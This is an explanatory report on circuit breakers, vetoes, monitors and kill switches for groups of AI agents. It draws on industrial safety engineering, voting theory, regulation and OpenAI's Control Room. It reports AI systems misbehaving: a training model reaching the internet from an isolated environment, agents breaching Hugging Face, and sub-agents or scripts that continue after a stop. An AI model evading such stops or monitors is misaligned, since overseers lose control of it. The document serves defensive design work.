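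Published rules help people prepare. In March 2020, differences between the exchanges' procedures caused some confusion at the first halt and less at later ones. NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) reminds certain firms that they must take part in an industry-wide test at least once a year. The payment company could also tell staff and suppliers what happens during a halt, and rehearse it, but it doesn't need to publish the exact threshold. A fraudster who knew that the fourth switched vote stopped all payments might rush a forged invoice through after the third, which would be a version of the magnet effect. No such rush is known among language-model agents.

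Exchanges also plan how to reopen. They collect orders during a halt, then hold an auction to set a single reopening price. If that price would fall outside set limits, some exchanges widen the limits and try again five minutes later. In March 2020, exchange-traded products on these exchanges were less likely to pause again soon after reopening, although they may have differed in other ways from products on other exchanges. After a half-day halt, the payment company would have about 100 payments waiting, which it could release in small, checked batches before returning to normal.

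The main difference between trading halts and a breaker for agents is what the monitor can observe. Computers recalculate the S&P 500 every second, and the breaker responds to the fall in the index, so nobody has to decide whether the lower price is justified. After a halt, everyone can see within minutes whether prices have settled. Nobody can continuously observe whether a consensus is sound. The monitor has only votes, reasons and switches, and the company may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the real supplier complains weeks later. If nobody complains, the record of a false consensus will show an ordinary payment unless a random check of released payments catches it.

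## What have industrial safety shutdowns shown?

An emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant may go unused for years, and it can break in that time without anyone noticing. Engineers have therefore developed ways to estimate how likely the system is to fail when needed, to find hidden faults, and to calculate how much protection extra monitors add. A circuit breaker for AI agents may also go unused for months, so its designers face the same problems.

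### A separate system for stopping

Engineers call such a shutdown a safety instrumented system. It consists of sensors, a logic solver (the controller that determines whether to stop the process) and final elements, such as valves or switches, that carry out the stop. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes a general standard for these systems, IEC 61508, and a version for process plants such as refineries and paper mills, IEC 61511. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003) reproduces the first edition of IEC 61511 unchanged, and IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) is a later edition.

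*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of university slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a storage tank. An ordinary control system regulates how fast the tank fills. If that system opens the inlet valve by mistake, the tank could overflow, so a second system with its own level sensor, logic solver and shutdown valve can stop the flow.

The 61508 Association (2023), an industry body, gives several reasons for keeping the shutdown system separate from ordinary control. A fault in ordinary control is less likely to disable the shutdown, engineers can change either system without affecting the other, and the shutdown is easier to test and to protect from tampering. The separation covers sensors and wiring as well as the controller. Under IEC 61511, a plant must assume that its ordinary control system reduces risk by less than a factor of ten, unless that system itself meets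 the standard. The standard also notes that the control system may start the accident.

In the payment company, the eight agents are the ordinary control system. If a monitor runs on its own server but reads the same supplier record as the agents, it has a separate controller and a shared sensor. It would miss the altered bank details for the same reason they did.

### Stopping when the power fails

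In a *fail-safe* design, a loss of power causes a shutdown. Many shutdown valves need air pressure or electricity to stay open, and a spring closes them if that supply fails. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the current stops, whether from a power failure or a deliberate shutdown, the rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction.

For equipment that needs power to act, IEC 61511 requires a backup supply and a way to detect a broken circuit, such as a small current constantly flowing through the wires. The standard also normally requires a manual stop, such as an emergency button, that works without the logic solver.

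The payment company could build its breaker the same way, with payment software that sends money only after receiving a fresh all-clear from the monitor. If the monitor crashed, payments would stop. If the software instead paid unless the monitor sent a stop signal, a crash would remove the protection and nothing would look wrong. However, the fail-safe version causes a false halt every time the monitor crashes.

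### Finding hidden faults

Fail-safe design does not help if a valve has rusted in the open position. Staff find such faults with *proof tests*, triggering the shutdown on purpose to check that it works. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a component that develops two hidden faults per million hours and is tested once a year. On average, it would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one. Staff at a plant with 25 such components should expect to find a broken one about every two years.

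A test is most informative when it covers the whole path from detection to the blocked payment. The company could put a forged invoice for a dummy account into the queue and confirm that no transfer goes out. If staff checked only that an alarm appeared on a screen, they would not learn whether it stops the payment. In a separate guide to the calculations, the 61508 Association (2023) includes a term for the faults that an incomplete test misses.

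Testing and repair often require a *bypass*, which temporarily disables part of the shutdown. A bypass can be more dangerous than hidden faults. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, either of two devices can stop the process, and a repair takes a month. If the plant keeps running with both devices disconnected during repairs, the shutdown is unavailable 0.146% of the time because of repairs and 0.0026% because of hidden faults. Disconnecting only the broken device would remove more than 95% of the repair risk. IEC 61511 requires a key or password for bypass switches, and an alarm or a set procedure to tell the operator that a bypass is active.

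### How many monitors should it take to halt?

Plants often install several sensors and let them vote. In *k-out-of-n* voting, the system halts if at least k of its n monitors call for it. Suppose that each monitor misses a share m of real faults and trips falsely in a share f of sound cases, all independently. Then

missed halts = Σ C(n, i) (1 − m)ⁱ mⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k − 1

false halts = Σ C(n, i) fⁱ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

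where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i monitors from n.

If three monitors each miss 10% of faults, for example, a two-out-of-three vote misses a fault when exactly two of them miss it or all three do. The chance is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. With a false-trip rate of 2% for each monitor, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule for halting | Missed halts | False halts | False halts among 200 sound payments a day |
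|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, no vote | 10% | 2% | 4 a day |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 5.9% | about 12 a day |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.12% | one every 4 days |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.0008% | less than one a year |
| Two of four | 0.37% | 0.23% | one every 2 days |

Two-out-of-three voting causes fewer false halts and misses fewer faults than a single monitor, which explains much of its popularity. Requiring all three monitors to agree nearly eliminates false halts but misses more faults than a single monitor would. Many reactors have four channels and shut down when any two signal a fault, so staff can take one channel out for testing and still have a two-out-of-three vote.

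Voting cannot remove every kind of false halt. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, distinguish faulty detectors from false demands, such as sunlight that resembles a fire, or the real flame of a welder's torch. Every working detector may respond to the torch, so adding detectors doesn't help. Similarly, if five agents switch their votes because the supplier really has changed banks, every monitor that counts switches will count the same five.

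### The standard formulas

The table treats each monitor's error as a new chance event in every case, but a valve that sticks stays stuck until somebody finds out. Engineers therefore calculate the *probability of failure on demand*, or PFD, the average chance that the shutdown is broken when it is needed. If each monitor develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate λ and is tested at intervals of τ, the chance that it is broken grows from zero just after a test to about λτ just before the next, and averages λτ/2.

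A k-out-of-n system can no longer halt once n − k + 1 monitors are broken. If the monitors fail independently and are all tested together,

PFD = C(n, n − k + 1) × (λτ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ / (n − k + 2)

For two-out-of-three voting, this simplifies to (λτ)². If λτ is 0.02, a single monitor has a PFD of 0.01 and the group of three has a PFD of 0.0004. Squaring 0.01 and multiplying by the three possible pairs gives 0.0003, which is too low because the monitors are tested together, so their chances of being broken all peak just before the test. Testing them on different dates lowers the group's PFD.

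These figures leave out common-cause failure. The usual correction is the *beta factor*, β, the fraction of a monitor's faults that disable all the others too. The formula for two-out-of-three voting becomes

PFD = ((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ/2

With β at 10%, the first term is 0.0003 and the second is 0.0010, for a total of about 0.0013. (A common shortcut leaves the first term at 0.0004 and gives 0.0014.) The shared tenth of the faults therefore accounts for about three quarters of the risk. Level 3 of the four shutdown levels in IEC 61511 requires a PFD below 0.001. The three monitors would meet that limit if their faults were independent, but with a tenth shared they reach only level 2.

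Adding monitors would barely help, because the second term does not depend on their number. If any one of three monitors could halt the plant, the PFD would be 0.000002 with independent faults but 0.0010 with β at 10%, which is hardly better than two-out-of-three voting.

Common causes also produce false halts. If each monitor trips falsely at a rate s, and it takes a time r to repair one that has, the rate of false halts is ns when any one monitor can halt the system. When k is two or more, it is approximately

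n × C(n − 1, k − 1) × ((1 − β)s)ᵏ × rᵏ⁻¹ + βs

Suppose that each of three monitors trips falsely once in ten years and takes a week to repair. If any one of them can halt the plant, false halts occur about every 3.3 years. With two-out-of-three voting, they would occur about once in 870 years if the causes of false trips were independent, and about once in 90 years if a tenth of those causes were shared. The shared fraction, β, may differ between false halts and missed ones, since rust that jams valves open will not make them close too early.

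### How often equipment fails together

For a long time, the oil and gas industry based its beta factors mainly on expert judgement and figures from nuclear plants. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, checked them against about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. They recommended values between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook.

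For sensors that measure pressure, level, temperature and flow, the value rose from 6% to 15%. In the example with λτ at 0.02, that change raises the PFD of two-out-of-three voting from about 0.0009 to 0.0018. The safety calculations for many existing plants may therefore have underestimated the PFD. However, individual installations differed widely from these averages. For some kinds of equipment, certain installations recorded no shared failures and others recorded a great many.

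The causes included poor design, corrosion, weather and maintenance mistakes. Under IEC 61511, designers should check whether a single cause could disable more than one layer of protection. The standard gives the example of material that could clog both a relief valve and the shutdown's sensors, even though these devices do different jobs.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software does not wear out, so engineers hoped that programs written separately would fail independently. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Swedish railways ran pairs of programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red if the two disagreed. Researchers proposed similar pairs for reactor shutdown systems. Some supporters also wanted to test the programs by running them on a huge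 number of inputs and treating every matching answer as correct.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 test cases before it ran on a million more. A version failed a test case if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had already gone through several million tests.

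Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, and in more than half of those at least three programs failed. In two tests, eight failed at once.

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found that some programmers had made the same mistake. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Other joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. Programs can therefore fail together without sharing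 a mistake, because different mistakes can cause failures on the same difficult input.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at UCLA, and his former students sharply criticized the result. As quoted in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they called the work a casual class project with too little testing and too small a problem, and said their own more disciplined studies had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA studies that had published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults in the code does not show how often programs fail together, and that no UCLA study had statistically tested whether programs fail independently.

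Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a vote gives a wrong output only if the mistaken programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no output has also failed. That is reasonable for missile defence, but a system with a safe state can stop when its programs disagree, as the Swedish signals did.

The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from a NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics. The group repeated the test by running 20 programs, developed with a method close to UCLA's, on 921,000 inputs, and also rejected independence (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). Both experiments used small programs, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other applications. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental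 Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

Voting still reduced failures in the 1986 experiment, from about 700 per million tests for a single program to about 40 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed about once per million tests. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have expected a system about 40 times more reliable than the real one.

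The question is practical again now that language models can write programs cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started to generate many versions of the same program.

### Three copies are not three monitors

The students had different teachers and worked up to 3,000 miles apart. Three monitors running on the same language model have much more in common, usually including the log they read. Even models from different companies share many errors, as described earlier.

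Suppose each monitor in the voting table still misses 10% of faults, but half of its misses are shared by all three monitors and the rest are independent. If any one monitor can halt a payment, the group now misses 5.0% of faults instead of 0.1%. With two-out-of-three voting, it misses 5.8% instead of 2.8%. If all the misses are shared, every rule misses 10%, so three monitors catch no more faults than one.

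Monitors that work in different ways and use different information are more likely to fail separately. For example, the company could count switched votes with a simple program, compare the account number with last year's bank statements, and have a clerk phone the supplier about large changes. The altered supplier record would get past the count but probably not the other two checks. This argument is based only on how the checks work, so the company would still need to run all three on past cases with known answers to see how often they fail together.

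### How agents differ from valves

A shutdown valve can stick open, close too early or leak, and engineers can estimate how often each happens from decades of maintenance records. But according to IEC 61511, many design faults can be assessed only qualitatively. All the errors of a language-model monitor are closer to design faults. The model does not wear out, so its weaknesses are present from the start and appear only on certain inputs, like those of the 27 programs. No handbook lists its failure rate. A measured miss rate applies only to cases like those in the test, and a forger will deliberately look for others.

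If a plant wants to use a general-purpose controller in a level-2 shutdown because of its good service record, the 2003 edition of the standard requires an assessment showing, among other things, that the controller uses no artificial intelligence.

A valve also has a known safe position, usually open or shut, but some processes don't. Rausand notes in *System Reliability Theory* that some safe states last only while the equipment is under continuous control. A reactor, for example, keeps producing heat after its control rods go in, so it needs cooling for days. At Fukushima in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake. The tsunami then knocked out most of the backup generators at once, a common-cause failure, and all three cores melted.

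Holding a payment is closer to closing a valve, because the company can usually send the money the next day. But IEC 61511 also tells designers to look for states that are safe individually but dangerous together, such as several vessels all releasing gas into the same flare. Similarly, holding one supplier's invoice for a day does little harm, but holding all 200 payments might leave a small supplier unable to pay its staff.

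## Who may veto an action, and who may restart?

Four parties could hold a veto over a payment. They differ in what they can see, how quickly they can act and how they tend to fail:

| Holder | What it can see | Speed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deciding agent | The invoice file and, in a debate, the other agents' votes | Seconds | It gives in to the others or shares their mistake |
| A separate monitor | The log of votes and reasons, plus any outside records it can reach | Seconds, or minutes if it challenges the answer | It overlooks whatever it does not measure |
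| A human supervisor | The file, and anything a phone call can establish | Minutes to hours, in working hours | Under a heavy load, the person approves out of habit |
| The real supplier | Its own bank details and what it delivered | Days or weeks, unless the company asks first | It hears too late, or objects out of self-interest |

The supplier knows its own account number, so one call to it can settle a question that eight agents cannot. But it will not notice a diverted payment until the money fails to arrive, so its veto is useful only if the company asks before paying, using contact details that were on file before the change. The veto should also be narrow, because a supplier allowed to block any payment could hold up a justified deduction from its bill.

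The firm that provides the AI model is another outside party. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT gets to use the switch when AI is part of a larger product. According to TechTarget, some companies already add terms resembling a kill switch to their contracts with AI vendors. The vendor can cut off a faulty model but usually cannot tell whether a particular invoice is genuine.

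A veto also covers only the actions its holder controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. An organisation can stop any agent in a system it governs alone, but once other organisations' agents take part, it cannot stop all of them. The payment company can always refuse to pay, but it cannot stop a supplier's agent from sending more invoices.

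### A veto inside the group

If all eight agents must approve, each has a veto, but an agent that sees seven approvals might not use it. For example, all five agents that objected to the forged email gave in after one message.

Blind voting protects an objection long enough for somebody to record it. The company can then decide that a first-round objection stays in force until someone outside the group clears it. If every objection counted, and each agent wrongly rejected 1% of sound invoices independently of the others, about 15 of the day's 200 payments would be on hold. Fewer payments would be held if the rule covered only objections that name a checkable fact, such as an account number that does not match.

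Another option is to appoint a dissenter, an agent instructed to argue against the majority. Studies of people give some reason to expect this to help. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged the lengths of lines after hearing other people give an obviously wrong answer. They went along with the wrong answer only about a quarter as often when one other person answered correctly. But *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that people playing the role of dissenter were less effective at stimulating good thinking in a group than people who really disagreed.

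An agent that always objects also gives no information by voting, and if it had a veto, it would block everything. The company could instead tell the agent to look for a reason not to pay, and hold the payment only if it finds one. The agent should start without seeing the earlier discussion, like the agent that disproved the OpenSSL flaw in Agarwal's project.

A monitor from a different model family avoids some of the errors that copies of one model share, though the findings of Kim and colleagues suggest that many would remain. Changing the monitor's inputs may help more than using a model from another developer.

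### When everyone has a veto

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that requiring unanimity can make mistakes more likely if voters think strategically, even though it lets a single doubter stop one. Their paper is about juries, but the model applies to any decision to approve or reject.

They assume that each voter gets one private clue, which is right with probability p, independently of the others. The voters want the same outcome and vote simultaneously without talking. Each voter knows the voting rule and casts the vote with the best expected result, even if their own clue suggests a different vote.

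Under unanimity, an agent's vote changes the result only if all the others approve, so a strategic agent votes as if they had. Suppose that valid and invalid invoices are equally common, p is 0.8, and one of eight agents has a clue that points to fraud. If the other seven vote honestly and all approve, seven clues point to a valid invoice and one to fraud, so the odds that the invoice is valid are 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. The agent should then ignore its own clue and approve.

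If every agent ignored its clue, however, the approvals would mean nothing. The model settles between the two extremes. Agents with a good clue always approve, and agents with a bad clue approve with a probability s that makes them indifferent between the two votes:

(a/b)ⁿ⁻¹ = qp / ((1 − q)(1 − p))

Here a = p + (1 − p)s is the chance that an agent approves a valid invoice, b = (1 − p) + ps is the chance that it approves an invalid one, and q is how sure the agents want to be before paying. If wrongly paying and wrongly refusing are equally bad, q is 0.5 and s comes to 0.72. The results are:

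| Rule | Invalid invoices approved | Valid invoices approved |
|---|---|---|
| All eight must approve, honest votes | 1 in 390,000 | 17% |
| All eight must approve, strategic votes | 13% | 63% |
| Five of eight must approve, honest votes | 1% | 94% |

If the rule requires five of eight votes, the agents gain nothing by voting against their clues, so honest voting is also the strategic choice. Under unanimity, adding voters raises the share of invalid invoices approved, from 8% with three strategic agents towards 16% in very large groups. If the rule instead requires a fixed share of the votes that is less than 100%, the risk falls towards zero as the group grows.

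The argument depends heavily on jurors being banned from talking. Peter Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, showed that if jurors have similar aims and can hold a practice vote first, they have good reason to reveal their clues, and unanimity then works well. Laboratory evidence is mixed. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, found that many people voted against their own clue under unanimity, roughly as the theory predicts, but that groups made fewer errors equivalent to convicting the innocent under unanimity than under majority rule.

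It is also unclear how far language-model agents would behave this way. Eight agents that read the same file do not have independent clues, and an agent may never consider when its vote matters. Still, an agent that knows seven others must also approve might rely on them to catch its mistakes. The company can easily reduce this risk by leaving the voting rule out of the agents' instructions and asking each one only for its own judgement of the invoice.

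### One to stop, several to resume

Many organisations let one person stop an operation but require several to agree before it resumes. During a NASA countdown, for example, a single engineer can call a hold, and the launch director polls the team before launch.

The costs of the two mistakes explain the difference. Suppose another day on hold would cost the payment company $500, while restarting with the fault still present would lose $50,000. Waiting is cheaper if the chance that the fault is still present exceeds 500/50,000, or 1%. One mismatched account number is enough to put the chance above 1%, so one person can reasonably stop the payments immediately. Showing that the chance has fallen below 1% takes evidence about the cause, the repair and the monitors, and there may be no single person who has all of it.

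Requiring several signatures brings back the problem of unanimity, because each manager may sign assuming the others have checked. Giving each signatory a separate question is safer. The accounts clerk could confirm that the supplier's details are right, an engineer could confirm that the breaker passed its tests, and the finance manager could decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

This asymmetry makes less sense when halting is dangerous. IT Brew notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. The company might therefore let any one of the four parties hold a single invoice but require two managers to keep all 200 payments on hold beyond the first day.

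### How a veto can be abused

A party that can stop everything alone, and must consent before anything resumes, has a power worth buying. The classic case is the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, where the *liberum veto* (free veto) let one deputy end a session and cancel every law it had passed. Władysław Siciński set the precedent in 1652, when he refused to let a session run past its legal term.

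About a third of the roughly 150 sessions of Poland's parliament between 1573 and 1763 passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. Only one session succeeded during the roughly 30-year reign of Augustus III. Polish magnates and foreign powers bribed deputies to object. A constitution abolished the veto in 1791, but Poland's neighbours had already taken part of the country in 1772, and they had divided up the rest by 1795. The veto made reform much harder, but the state's small army and low revenue also contributed to the country's loss.

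A deputy did not have to give a good reason for objecting, and one objection destroyed unrelated laws along with the one at issue. A corrupted agent with an equally broad veto, or a forger who learned how to trigger such a veto, could stop all of the company's payments.

Requiring a stated reason would make this harder, particularly if the reason is one that someone else can check, such as "the account number differs from last year's bank statement" rather than "this invoice seems unusual." The company can also track how often each holder's objections turn out to be right, and review the veto rights of any holder that is nearly always wrong.

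Limiting the scope of a veto reduces what someone can gain by abusing it. In the US Senate, a single member can block a request for unanimous consent, but a bill blocked this way can still go through the slower ordinary procedure. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026, Senator John Kennedy sought unanimous consent to advance a bill requiring advanced AI models to have a kill switch. Senator Rand Paul objected and gave his reasons, and his objection was enough to stop the request.

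A veto can also expire, at which point the case should go to a second reviewer, who must either renew the hold with reasons or release the payment. This reviewer should be someone other than the person who imposed the hold, and the payment should stay on hold until the reviewer decides. If the payment instead went out automatically after 48 hours, a forger would only have to wait. The supplier can appeal to get the same review sooner.

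### A restart procedure

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents: NIST, which develops technical standards, the NSA, an intelligence agency, and CISA, which works on cybersecurity. The National Law Review summarizes them, including the steps before a restart. Adapted to the forged email, a restart might go as follows:

1. *Preserve the records.* The company saves the votes, messages, instructions, model version and supplier record as they stood at the halt. The agencies also recommend keeping rejected actions and tool calls, which show what an agent tried to do as well as what it did. This has to come first, because restarting the agents or correcting the supplier record could destroy evidence.
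2. *Find the cause.* A clerk phones the supplier and learns that the email is a forgery. The agencies advise having people verify key facts and cross-checking them with models from outside the family involved, since a model from the same family might repeat the error. They also recommend checking similar agents for the same failure. The company would therefore review other recent changes of bank details, including those on payments that have already gone out.
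3. *Test the monitors.* Staff correct the fault, then run a proof test with the forged invoice itself, since the practices suggest replaying an incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. The company should replay some genuine bank changes too, because a breaker that blocked all of them would also pass the first test.
4. *Resume in part.* Routine repeat orders go first, with a clerk reading each one. If 60 checked payments contain no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. It takes about 300 to bring that down to 1%. At 50 a day, changed bank details and other hard payments would need six days to reach 300, so they should stay under review longer.
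5. *Record who accepted the remaining risk.* The record names the person, the evidence, what is still unknown and when the decision comes up for review. The agencies recommend documenting both the decision to restart and the remaining risk, and resuming only if senior leaders are satisfied.

Passing the replay shows only that the repaired system would catch the old forgery. Another forger may use a different method, so the fourth step checks live payments. Under the practices, recovery for agents still in training should also not reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident or make that behaviour harder to detect next time.

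If the halt was a false alarm, most of these steps are short. The company still needs the record, because repeated false alarms with the same cause are a reason to change the measure or the threshold.

### What laws and official guidance require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output, and can interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The design must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

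The Act is binding law, but Article 14 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Paying suppliers is not a listed use, so Article 14 would probably not cover the payment company even after those dates.

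Article 14's only rule about agreement concerns people. When a system identifies somebody remotely from a face or other physical trait, the user may not act on the match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, which is close to a blind vote. There are some exceptions for police and border work. The article has no procedure for restarting a system after a stop.

The closest counterpart in the United States is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It would apply only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee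 on 26 November 2026.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include interfering with a shutdown, hiding actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The response would have to be proportionate. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, without giving the government direct access to its servers.

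The bill makes stopping much easier than resuming. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no tests that a company could pass to be allowed to restart.

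The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. It may therefore not cover the breach that preceded it, in July 2026, when agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began in an internal test with an unreleased OpenAI model.

Kennedy's Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would let the companies decide whether to use the switch. The Frontier Act, another House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

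The NIST, NSA and CISA practices are already in use as voluntary guidance. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies call these agents "super intelligence" because, according to ExecutiveGov, an executive order told them to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The Vanguard USA reports that the practices call for shutdown policies covering unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or are tampered with. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect courts and insurers to treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct.

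The forged email would probably not count as a control incident under these practices. Their definition covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed, and excludes actions that result from planted instructions. The eight agents were doing their assigned job, and the deception came from outside.

Neither Article 14 nor the House bill sets a limit on agreement among agents, and the published accounts of the agencies' practices describe no such limit. Their triggers concern what a system does, such as evading a monitor, causing damage or leaving its assigned task. If eight agents unanimously approved a forged invoice within their authority, none of these triggers would apply, so the company would have to write its own rule about agreement.

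## How is a halt enforced across many agents?

The payment company can stop all eight of its agents from sending money by blocking the payment software. Larger groups are harder to stop because their agents may start other agents, use several tools and run on machines that different teams manage. A halt order may reach only some of these agents, and the rest will keep working.

### Where a stop order can take effect

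Suppose each of the eight payment agents has a sub-agent that fetches delivery notes and supplier records. The company could enforce a stop in five places:

| Where the order takes effect | What stops | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinating program, which hands out invoices and counts votes | New invoices and new votes | Sub-agents that have already started, and payments already in the queue |
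| The gateway to tools | Every tool call that passes through it | The agents themselves, and any tool they can reach another way |
| Credentials | New logins to the bank | Sessions that are already open, and any accounts the agents have created |
| The network | Traffic across the blocked boundary | Everything inside the boundary |
| The servers that run the model | New model output | Ordinary programs, including scripts the agents wrote earlier |

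Stopping the supervisor, the program that starts and coordinates the sub-agents, is the easiest of these, but a sub-agent often runs as a separate program and can keep running after the supervisor stops. It might go on requesting records or retry a failed payment. A common remedy is a lease, a permission to run that expires after perhaps a minute unless the supervisor renews it. Software outside the sub-agent has to enforce the expiry.

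The gateway can refuse a payment even if all eight agents have approved it, but it can't block tools that bypass it. Cancelling credentials covers those tools too, but many services issue a temporary pass at login and accept it until it expires. If the bank's pass lasts an hour and the password is cancelled at noon, the agents could still pay until one o'clock. A network block takes effect sooner, but it can also disconnect the monitor and the people handling the incident, so they need a separate connection.

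Without model output, an agent cannot choose another step, whatever tools it has. But a script it had already written to retry payments every five minutes would still run. In TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argues that kill switches have to sit lower still, in the hardware itself, because software safeguards assume that the hardware will work as it should.

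None of these measures recalls a payment that has already gone out. For a serious halt, the company would probably close the gateway first, since that protects the money, then stop the model servers and cancel the credentials.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI enforces stops at the model servers. On 9 November 2026 it announced Control Room, a central system that can cut off any research job, such as a training run or an evaluation, from the model it uses. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out how it works:

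1. The job registers with Control Room, which gives it an identifier and links it to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. The job sends this identifier with every request for model output.
3. Before answering, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
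5. The engine refuses the job's later requests. The job's own code keeps running, but it gets no more output.

A stop applies to every model and engine the job uses, while other jobs continue. Sub-agents would therefore stop with their supervisor if they used its identifier, but would keep running if they had registered as separate jobs.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) says OpenAI put the check in the engines because research teams write their own job code and change it often, so a safeguard in that code could easily break. The engines have fewer, more uniform request paths.

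A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system saves (caches) recent permissions and reuses them instead of checking with the central service on every request. This reduces the load on that service, but a stopped job can keep running until its saved permission expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests. At the announcement, this applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company expected to cover the rest within days. According to Clubic, OpenAI also searches continuously for engines running outside the system.

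Control Room by itself is a kill switch. It becomes part of a circuit breaker when a monitor triggers it, which Clubic reports OpenAI allows in serious cases without waiting for a person. The monitors look for behaviour including unauthorized access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but they do not measure agreement.

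The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to stop a job or how many of those stops followed false alerts. It also has not published independent assessments of the system's speed or of whether a job could get around it.

### Detection, decision and cut-off

A fast switch shortens only the last part of the response:

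response time = detection + decision + cut-off

In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. According to CIOL, the monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the request and a human reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes later, but the run continued until someone stopped it by hand, roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

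Most of the delay seems to have come from deciding whether to stop the run. NDTV quotes OpenAI's explanation that staff had expected the run to stop automatically and, when it did not, were unsure whether it should have. They may have taken the missing halt as a sign that the alert was not serious. Control Room would not have shortened this delay, because its 35 seconds begin only when somebody orders the halt. If the monitor had triggered the halt as soon as it raised the alert, the whole response would have taken less than 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent on detection.

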